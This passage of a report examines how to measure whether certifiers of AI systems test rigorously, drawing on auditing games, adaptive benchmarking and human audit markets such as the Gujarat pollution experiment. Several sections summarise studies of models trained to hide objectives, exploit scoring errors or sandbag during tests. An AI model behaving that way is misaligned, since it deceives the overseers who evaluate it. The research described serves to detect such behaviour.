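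A certifier needs to know whether a system falls above or below the pass mark, so the relevant information is the information at that mark. If the pass mark is θ = 0 and every question has a discrimination of 1, a hundred questions with a difficulty of 0 give total information of 25 and a standard error of 0.2. A hundred easy questions, with a difficulty of −3, give total information of 4.5 and a standard error of 0.47. A system at the pass mark would answer 95 percent of the easy questions correctly, and the certifier would need about 550 of them to match the precision of the first set. The gap measure also applies here. The easy set provides 18 percent of the information that a hundred questions could have provided, so the gap is 82 percent.

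*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied item response theory to language models. It used the answers of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of questions in six benchmarks. Its method, Fluid Benchmarking, updates the estimate of a new model's ability after each answer and picks the question with the most Fisher information at that level, so strong models quickly move on to hard questions.

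A test of adaptive question selection used saved versions of six models at different stages of training. It measured how well the score on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another that tests the same skill. With 50 adaptively chosen questions, the average error in rank was 8.8. With randomly chosen questions and ordinary scoring, it was 15.2 for 50 questions and 9.1 for 500. The adaptive method also avoided questions with wrong answer keys. On one benchmark, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 of these on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

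An outsider could use the same estimates to check a certifier's choice of questions. The outsider would need the list of questions and a public record of how other models answered them to calculate how much information the list provided at the pass mark, and how much the best list of that length would have provided. Public leaderboards have the necessary data for popular benchmarks, but nobody has it for a certifier's private questions unless certifiers pool their results.

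The estimates go out of date when a new model is better than all the models that supplied the data. Questions that no earlier model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't tell which of them are hardest for the new model. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular updates. Item response theory also has a more basic limit for safety work, because it measures an ability and many flaws aren't abilities. Leaking customer data once in ten thousand conversations doesn't place a chatbot low on any scale of skill. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers will also look like a weak one.

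### Seeded faults and auditing games

The most direct way to find out what a certifier would notice is to plant a known flaw in a system and see whether the certifier finds it. The share of planted flaws that it finds estimates 1 − *f*. This figure is easy to inflate on its own, since a certifier that fails every system catches every planted flaw. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) says that auditors should report their detection rate and false alarm rate together or not at all. The experimenter therefore has to mix in clean systems with the flawed ones.

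AI researchers have run such tests in the form of auditing games, in which people or AI agents search a model for something planted in it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the way its answers were scored and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that searched for this hidden objective found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that failed could only query the model from outside, while a successful team had its weights and training data. This is consistent with the view that access matters, but the test involved only one model, and only one team lacked the weights and training data. Three successes in four attempts are also compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent.

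The next large game went badly for the searchers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, gave them five models. Two hid their abilities during tests, and three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the searchers had classified one model correctly. They had missed one that was hiding its abilities and accused all three decoys. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right.

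Training on one correct worked example was enough to bring out the full performance of every model that was holding back. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made them look as if they had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including those from an earlier practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

*AuditBench* gets a larger sample by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors, including constant flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the models not to confess, and made a model for each combination, 56 in all. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses.

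When the agent could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, its guesses included the planted behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. One tool meant to make the model more honest lowered it to 22.3 percent by giving the agent false leads. The same agent could therefore find the planted behavior more than twice as often with one tool as with another, although the better tools also used extra computing.

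The way the flaws were planted mattered about as much. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviors. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the seeded systems. Because every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behavior, the results don't include a false-alarm rate.

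Other work suggests that false alarms can be common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor read models' answers and either described a hidden quirk or concluded there was none. When the instructions forbade models to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely cleared a model that had no quirk.

Low detection rates can have causes other than low effort or bad incentives. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to check records of AI research projects, about half of which a researcher had deliberately sabotaged. The auditors had no client to please, and they had AI assistants and 90 minutes per record. They fully identified 17 percent of the planted faults. At one cutoff for suspicion, they flagged 51 percent of the sabotaged records and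 31 percent of the honest ones, which gives about 0.03 bits of information per record, the same as the easy test. The best AI auditor in the study, Claude Fable 5.1, probably did better than the people, fully identifying 32 percent of the faults.

### How many seeded systems are enough

If good and easy testing differ a lot, a small number of seeded systems can tell them apart. Suppose that good testing finds 70 percent of planted flaws and easy testing finds 10 percent. An overseer sends a certifier ten seeded systems and counts it as careful if it finds at least four of the flaws. The probability of finding exactly *k* out of *n* flaws, when each has a probability *d* of being found, is

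$$\binom{n}{k}d^k(1-d)^{n-k}$$

Adding up the cases shows that a careful certifier would find three or fewer about 1 percent of the time, and a certifier that relies on easy tests would find four or more about 1 percent of the time. The table compares this design with three others. Its last two rows use the detection rates from *AuditBench* for the best tool and for ordinary conversation.

| Flaws found by better and weaker testing | Seeded systems | Flaws needed to count as careful | Better tester misjudged | Weaker tester misjudged |
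|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 10% | 5 | 2 | 3% | 8% |
| 70% and 10% | 10 | 4 | 1% | 1% |
| 58% and 35.5% | 10 | 5 | 20% | 26% |
| 58% and 35.5% | 100 | 47 | 1% | 1% |

An overseer can use ten systems to catch a certifier that barely tests, but needs about a hundred to tell good testing from mediocre testing. Few overseers could afford to build that many. An overseer could pool results across all certifiers under the same payment rules, which would show whether those rules are associated with weaker testing, but not which certifiers are weak.

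These figures assume that each seeded system is a separate trial. In *AuditBench*, the agent with ordinary conversation found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Ten systems with the same kind of flaw would mostly show whether the certifier knows how to find that kind. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling that applies here too. If the results on any two of *n* systems have a correlation of ρ, the whole set is worth only

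$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With a correlation of 0.2, ten systems are worth 3.6. An overseer should therefore vary the flaws, and should give the same set to every certifier it wants to compare.

Testing a certifier also requires many clean systems. If the certifier raises no false alarms on ten clean systems, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it raises none on 60, the upper limit falls to 5 percent.

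### What planted flaws miss

An experimenter can only plant flaws that somebody has thought of, so a certifier may do well on these and badly on the next kind to appear. Goyal and colleagues found such a gap in their lie detectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on types they had not seen. More training examples often slightly lowered the score on unseen types, probably because the detectors became more specialised. A certifier that practises on a known set of planted flaws could specialise in the same way.

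Some flaws escape every auditor. For 16 of the 33 planted faults in the study by Shenoy and colleagues, no human auditor identified the fault even partly. The experimenters could detect these misses only because they had a list of the faults, and no such list exists for natural flaws. Adding more AI auditors may not help much if they share blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent opinions. If the best available test has the same blind spots as the certifier's, the measured gap between them will be small even though the flaw remains.

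Planted flaws can also differ from natural ones. Developers usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model further on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of such training inside the model, so a certifier with internal access may find a planted flaw more easily than one that arose gradually.

The bias can also run the other way, because some models with planted behaviors may be harder to audit than real products. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two published sets of such models and found that the training had often damaged the models' ordinary conversation and reasoning. In 19 models from one of the sets, a common tool for reading a model's internal state worked better on the less damaged ones. They reduced the damage by averaging each altered model with the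 original, and built a set with more realistic flaws, such as a bias towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women.

The materials that come with a system can also change the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving an automated auditor a codebase sometimes led it to draw out less bad behavior. A detection rate measured with one set of documents and tools may not hold for a certifier that works with different ones.

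The most serious weakness for incentives is that a certifier that recognises a seeded system could test it carefully and keep giving everyone else easy tests. If a certifier recognises half of the seeded systems and finds 70 percent of the flaws in those and 10 percent in the other half, it will find 40 percent overall. With ten seeded systems and a cutoff of four flaws, it would count as careful 62 percent of the time.

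An overseer can check part of this risk beforehand. Wang, Bau and Wallace gave an AI classifier examples of reasoning from an altered model and from the original, then asked it which model had written each of 100 new answers. Accuracy near 50 percent means the two are hard to tell apart. The altered models in one published set did poorly on this check, scoring on average less than half of what an indistinguishable model would. Even a convincing model is not enough if it comes from an unknown company with no customers, so the overseer may also need a real client willing to submit the seeded system as its own.

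## Showing that incentives caused the weak testing

A certifier that finds only one planted flaw in ten may be trying to keep its clients happy, or it may be bad at finding flaws. To tell which, researchers need a comparison in which only the certifier's incentives change. The best examples come from pollution audits, credit ratings and vehicle inspections. In most of them, inspectors reported false results or skipped work. Distortion in the strict sense means a shift to easier tests, so it includes neither of these.

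### Comparisons that isolate incentives

Comparing pass rates can mislead when certifiers test different mixes of systems. Suppose two certifiers both use the hard test from the earlier example, which 95 percent of sound systems and 30 percent of flawed ones pass. Clients pay the first certifier, and 10 percent of their systems are flawed. A regulator pays the second and sends it suspicious systems, half of which are flawed. The first certifier passes 88.5 percent of systems and the second passes 62.5 percent, although their testing is equally rigorous.

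Real data can mislead just as much. Baghai and Becker (2015), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, studied Indian companies that bought consulting and other extra services from the agencies that rated them. Their ratings were about three notches (steps on the scale, such as from A to A+) better than other companies' ratings, even after allowing for industry. When Baghai and Becker compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year, the agency selling the extra services rated the company only 0.3 notches higher. Most of the original difference came from the kind of company that buys such services.

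Five kinds of evidence can do better than raw pass rates, though each has a weakness.

| Evidence | What it holds fixed | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same certifier under different payers | The certifier's skill and methods | One payer's systems may be better than the other's |
| Different certifiers on the same system | The system | The certifiers may differ in skill, or in what the client lets them see |
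| A change in payment rules that affects one certifier but not another | Lasting differences between the certifiers, and events that affect both | Something else may change for one of them at the same time |
| Random assignment of payment arrangements | Everything else, on average | If several things change together, nobody can tell which one mattered |
| Results bunched just inside a limit | Nothing, but the pattern shows that someone may be steering results | The client may be aiming for the limit honestly |

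Bunching just above the pass mark needs the most careful interpretation. If many certified chatbots scored 80 or 81 percent on a test with a pass mark of 80, the certifiers might have nudged failing scores upward, or the developers might have kept improving their chatbots until they passed and then stopped. Someone independent would have to repeat the tests to find out which had happened.

### The Gujarat experiment

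Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. As formal safeguards, the rules limit an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and allow the regulator to decertify auditors who file false reports.

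Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants also said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for 2009 and 2010. The 240 plants in the comparison group kept the usual system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

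- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

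Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants in the comparison group without warning the auditors. About 56 percent of the back-check readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported almost 85 percent. The difference of 29 percentage points is the rate of false compliance. The gap was larger for airborne particles, where auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit and the back-checks found that 59 percent did.

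The auditors' readings were also bunched just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73 percent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Plants could have caused this bunching honestly by spending just enough on pollution control to comply, but then the back-checks would have shown it too. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checkers found. An auditor who only wanted to flatter clients would have had no reason to hide their cleanest results. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a barely compliant number was cheaper than taking a measurement.

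The four changes together cut false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but did not end it. In the reformed group, 39 percent of auditors' particle readings still fell just inside the limit, compared with 14 percent of back-checks.

Some audit firms worked in both groups, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new arrangement. It had the same skills in both groups, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference. A stricter version of this comparison subtracts the back-check from each reading to allow for real differences in pollution. The result is in the same direction, but it is based on far fewer readings and is not statistically significant.

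Money is harder to rule out, because the new fee was nearly twice the usual price, and a strict test of incentives would have held the budget fixed. But the fee rose by about 21,000 rupees, while an auditor who had been skipping the measurements would have had to spend about 26,000 more to do them properly. On average, auditors would have made more by keeping the raise and continuing to make up numbers. The higher fee made honest work affordable, but most auditors would have needed some other reason to do it.

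The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because there were too few plants to test each one separately. The changes may also depend on each other. Without back-checks, for instance, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Two findings offer clues about the separate effects, though neither comes from random assignment. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the earlier trend. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants in the comparison group, which suggests that the fear of being caught had an effect of its own.

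Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it was concentrated at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punishes violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few extreme readings in the comparison group. Capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give evidence that the readings were real.

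In another part of the project, extra government inspections raised the number of visits from about two to about four per plant each year. Pollution did not fall significantly, according to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) for the project's funder. The inspectors cited more plants for violations, but a citation was still several steps away from a penalty.

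The auditors in Gujarat reported false results and probably skipped measurements. They did not choose easier tests, because the rules specified which pollutants to measure and how, so an auditor who wanted a dirty plant to pass had to lie. An AI certifier can often get the same result without lying by choosing a test that the system will pass. The experiment is strong evidence that outside checkers respond to who chooses, pays and monitors them, but it is an inference that AI certifiers would respond by changing their tests.

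### Who pays for credit ratings

American rating agencies began charging issuers, the companies whose bonds they rate, at different times, so their ratings can be compared before and after the change. Moody's switched in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category and the difference disappeared. The increase saved an average issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

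The published version of *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) reports that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where its conflict of interest was larger, either because the expected fee was higher or because the issuer's credit was weaker.

Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switches and reached a different conclusion, arguing that a contract with the issuer gives an agency more private information. More optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and these agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default, compared with investor-paid agencies.

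The same objection applies to AI. A developer may show its code and internal test results to a certifier it has chosen and trusts, but give as little as possible to one that a regulator has imposed. The two accounts of the 1970s are compatible, since S&P could have learned more about issuers in general and still been too generous to those that paid the most. Researchers have to check whether the bonds did as well as their ratings implied, because the level of a rating alone can't show whether it was too generous.

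Baghai and Becker did this for India, where a 2010 rule made agencies disclose how much of their income from each client came from services other than ratings. Their data cover 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015. Besides the average difference of 0.3 notches, they found that agencies were more generous to companies that paid them more for these services. The yearly default rate of these companies was about one percentage point higher than that of others with the same rating, compared with an average of 3.8 percent for the whole sample. It should have been no higher if the agencies had simply known these companies better.

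This makes better information an unlikely explanation for the Indian ratings. The evidence on defaults is weaker than the evidence on ratings because it compares different companies. Baghai and Becker also can't rule out that companies bought services from agencies that were already lenient, although they consider this implausible. The study shows that the ratings were too generous, but not whether analysts ignored what they had found, looked less carefully or used a more lenient method.

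Research on competition between agencies is more divided. Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) studied the rise of a third agency, Fitch, whose share of ratings in a typical industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In industries where Fitch gained more, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, and S&P's became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

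Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict, and found that companies' accounts predicted defaults as well in the industries where Fitch had grown as elsewhere. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used a different method to account for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. For government ratings, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did. These findings are too mixed to show that more competition among AI certifiers would make them more lenient.

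One study of credit ratings found something close to easier testing. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who compared two departments of the same agency. The department that brought in business used more favorable assumptions than the one that checked the accuracy of ratings. The checkers' judgments were also more accurate, and the difference between the departments predicted later downgrades. A favorable assumption in a rating model works much like an easy test, because it makes a good result more likely without anyone reporting a false number. But the two departments had different staff and jobs, so this comparison isolates the effect of incentives less well than the one between the same audit firm's work in two groups of plants.

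Kashyap and Kovrijnykh describe a study by Owusu-Ansah (2012), which found that Moody's downgrades of mortgage-related securities followed general house-price indices much more closely than private information about particular deals. Moody's may therefore have done little research on each deal, but without a comparison between payers, the finding doesn't show that incentives were the cause.

A payer other than the developer isn't always neutral. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which investor clients' positions biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A buyer that has already installed an AI system might want it to pass as much as the developer does, so a study of AI certifiers should compare those paid by the developer with those paid by someone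 who has no stake in the result.

### Vehicle inspections and factory audits

Garages that test cars' exhaust have a similar conflict of interest. In New York State, private garages do the testing, and many of them also repair cars. Drivers are more likely to come back if their car passes, since a driver whose car fails may replace it or go elsewhere.

On April 1, 2003, the state tightened two of its three pollution limits for older cars. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder (2012) studied cars from model years 1983 to 1990 in the three months before and after the change.

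| First reported test result | Before April 1 | After April 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Within both the old and new limits | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Within the old limits only | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Over both limits | 14.7% | 15.0% |

If the cars and the testing had stayed the same, about 71 percent of cars would have passed under the new limits, but 79 percent did. More than half of the cars that should have started to fail had apparently become cleaner, and the change appeared in the first business hours of April 1. Owners could not have repaired so many cars overnight. They also had little reason to repair them early, because a second test after a failure and repair was free. Among cars from 1996 or later, whose limits did not change, the pass rate was 97.9 percent in both periods.

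The rules made cheating easy. An inspector could stop the first test up to twice and didn't have to report the stopped tests. An inspector who saw that a car was about to fail could therefore stop the test, temporarily alter the car or connect the equipment to a cleaner one, and report the next result as the first. The improvements were so large that Pierce and Snyder suspect inspectors often swapped cars. Swapping cars is false reporting, but the unreported attempts have a close parallel in AI, where a certifier could run a test privately and decide afterwards whether to count it.

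The new limits meant that more customers were due to fail, but they did not change how anyone paid the garages, so the link to incentives is indirect. The garages' skill and equipment didn't change overnight either, so honest error is an unlikely explanation.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) tested the link to incentives more directly, using 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 New York garages. Garages with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Leniency rose with each additional competitor up to the sixth. New garages, which had few regular customers, were especially lenient when they faced competition.

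Bennett and colleagues checked whether areas with more garages just had cleaner cars by comparing cars that were easier and harder to cheat for. Garages tested older cars with a tailpipe probe, which an inspector can manipulate, but from 2004 they tested cars from 1996 onwards by reading the car's computer. Competition increased leniency more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Cleaner cars would not easily explain this difference, although garages choose where to open and the study had no random assignment. Like the work on New York's new limits, the study shows that garages gave false passes, not that they chose easier tests. If AI certifiers behave similarly, competition should have the largest effect on open-ended work such as red-teaming, where the certifier has the most discretion.

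Audits of working conditions in factories come closer to AI certification, because the auditor has to look for problems that the factory may be hiding. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when they had audited the factory before, and when the audit team had less training or experience. The result for training shows that skill matters as well as incentives. Who paid wasn't random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have had better conditions. And without back-checks, we can't tell whether auditors who reported fewer violations kept quiet about what they saw, looked less carefully or looked in easier places.

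### A study for AI certifiers

A study of AI certifiers could use the design of the Gujarat experiment, but it should keep the fee the same under every arrangement, evaluate each part of the reform separately, and record which tests the certifiers choose.

Researchers would recruit certifiers and developers and assign each certifier several systems at random. Every contract would provide the same fee, staff time, computing and access. The developer would decide whether the certifier got a second, well-paid contract in half of the cases, and a lottery would decide in the rest. Each certifier would work under both arrangements, so differences in skill would cancel out. Within each half, the researchers would announce back-checks for only some evaluations, which would show whether back-checks help even when the developer controls future work. In a further group, developers could choose their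 own certifiers, so that the researchers could measure the effect of certifier shopping.

The researchers would need a separate measurement for each kind of failure:

| Measurement | What it detects |
|---|---|
| The reported score, compared with the score when someone else repeats the same test | False reporting |
| Logged staff hours, computing and transcripts read, compared with the contract | Low effort |
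| The information that the chosen tests could yield, compared with the best tests affordable on the same budget | Easier tests |

Besides repeating the certifier's tests, as back-checkers did in Gujarat, the back-checkers would have to run tests of their own choosing. If a certifier runs an easy test honestly, anyone who repeats it will get much the same result, and the certifier will look accurate. To estimate how informative the certifier's tests were, the researchers would run them on a reference set of sound and flawed systems, including some with deliberately planted faults. The people who score the tests should not know which arrangement the certifier was working under.

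Back-checks are in one respect easier for AI than for pollution, because a developer can save an exact copy of the audited system, while a factory's emissions may change between the audit and the back-check. The same model may still give different answers to the same question, so back-checkers would need to repeat the tests often enough to allow for this.

If the certifiers' tests were equally weak under both arrangements, the researchers could check whether money was the reason by raising only the fee in some contracts.

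The number of evaluations needed depends on what the researchers measure. Suppose they count how many planted flaws certifiers find, and the true detection rates are 58 percent under one arrangement and 35.5 percent under the other, the best and ordinary rates from *AuditBench*. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of evaluations under each arrangement is about

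$$n=7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives 74, or about 150 evaluations in total, which would be expensive. Scoring the choice of tests would take far fewer evaluations. Suppose certifiers' tests capture 15 percentage points less of the available information when the developer controls future work, and that this difference varies between certifiers with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then 16 certifiers, each doing one evaluation under each arrangement, would be enough. The 15 and 20 points are guesses, which a small pilot study could replace with estimates.

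Several problems could make the effect look smaller than it is. Certifiers would know that researchers were watching, so they might test more carefully than usual. They might also save time by using one test plan under both arrangements. In Gujarat, back-checks in one group seem to have made some auditors more honest in the other. Developers that expect to fail might drop out, so researchers should assign the arrangements only after developers have committed to take part, and should report every withdrawal. About 30 percent of the plants in Gujarat filed no audit in a typical year, but the share was similar in both groups.

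Cheaper studies could use records that certifiers and clients already have. To compare certifiers on the same system, researchers would need the version that each one tested, its test plan and its total income from the client. To look for bunching, they would need scores and pass marks, along with every earlier attempt, including any that the certifier stopped early. If a government or insurer began to assign certifiers, researchers could compare test plans from before and after to see whether the tests changed, but only if someone had started collecting the plans beforehand. Most of these records are now confidential. The Indian study of credit ratings was possible only because a regulator had ordered the agencies to disclose what their clients paid them.

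## What is known about AI certifiers so far

The direct evidence on AI certifiers consists mainly of studies of one city's audit law, the terms on which evaluators of frontier models work, and the findings those evaluators have published. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, it includes no comparison of the tests that one certifier chose under different payers, and no back-checks that would show what a commercial certifier missed. A scandal in security auditing adds some indirect evidence. The studies of the city law are the most systematic.

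### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law disqualifies auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

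The required test is a short calculation. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement and can keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

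The audit must cover sex, race, and combinations of the two. It can leave out age, disability, and any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good candidates or treats equally qualified people alike.

An audit can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a serious problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. At nine of them, the tool selects 30 percent of men and 29 percent of women. At the tenth, it selects 30 percent of men and 12 percent of women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.4. The pooled ratio is 0.91, and the tenth employer can publish it. The city's rules made this test easy to pass, so pooling is a distortion only if an auditor does it to please a client.

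For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. So a missing report could mean that an employer was breaking the law, had no such tool, or had decided that its tool didn't count. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

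Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, or pooling and other choices may have raised the ratios. Employers with bad results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them, and this effect could be large. Suppose that all 391 employers had a tool and 30 percent of the tools fell below 0.8. If employers published one in sixteen of the good results and one in a hundred of the bad ones, the investigators would have found about 18 audits, 94 percent of them above 0.8. These publication rates are invented, but the example shows why we can't infer the number of biased tools in use from the published audits.

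*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with people who worked under New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools. It found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool until most companies considered their products exempt. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The finding about data access bears most directly on incentives, because it shows clients limiting what an auditor can examine, but it doesn't show that auditors accepted those limits to keep clients.

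In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported on how the city enforces the law. The city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. So an employer could skip the audit, or keep it private, with little fear of a penalty. These studies mostly cover whether employers commissioned and published audits, and provide much less evidence about how well the auditors worked.

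### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates. In March 2026, an anonymous group writing as deepdelver accused it of faking much of the process (*Delve*, 2026). The allegations mainly concern SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's security controls. Business customers often demand these reports before they buy software. Accountants' professional rules require auditors to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions.

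The group said that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical. It alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance and that the audit firms then signed them. It also said that Delve's platform offered clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. One author's company was told that no Delve client had ever failed an audit.

The same author described how Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the company threatened to go to a competitor. The lower price was also meant to include a second security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the company's systems. Even at $30 an hour, the penetration test alone would have used up the whole $6,000. According to the author, the company received only an automated scan. Auditors in Gujarat also charged less than a proper audit cost.

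The group estimated that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients had gone through the same two audit firms over six months. If the group is right, the arrangement also gave those firms an unusually strong reason to be lenient, because a firm that depends on one intermediary for hundreds of clients could lose all of them by failing a few. This would make *w*, the share of future profit at stake in the earlier comparison between refusing a certificate and risking exposure, very large.

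Delve denied the allegations. Its accusers say that when clients asked about the leak, Delve's leaders rejected everything and blamed jealous competitors. The accusers are anonymous, and at least some are dissatisfied clients. Their claims are not findings by a court, a regulator or the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body. Similar wording is weaker evidence than the count of 493 suggests, because honest auditors also use templates. The more serious allegation is that the conclusions were written before anyone had examined the evidence.

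Even if every allegation is true, the alleged conduct is fabrication rather than a shift to easier tests. Some of Delve's clients sell AI products, but a SOC 2 report covers things like who can access a company's data, and an auditor can complete one without testing a model. The affair is therefore only indirect evidence about AI testing, and is most relevant to management-system certificates, which also rely largely on documents the client supplies.

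### Who pays the evaluators of frontier models

Most evaluators of frontier models are nonprofits, and some refuse payment from developers. METR is funded by donations. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But it accepts access and tokens from the companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Transluce, another nonprofit, is taking no money for its current work at OpenAI, although OpenAI is covering the computing and providing equipment and a workspace.

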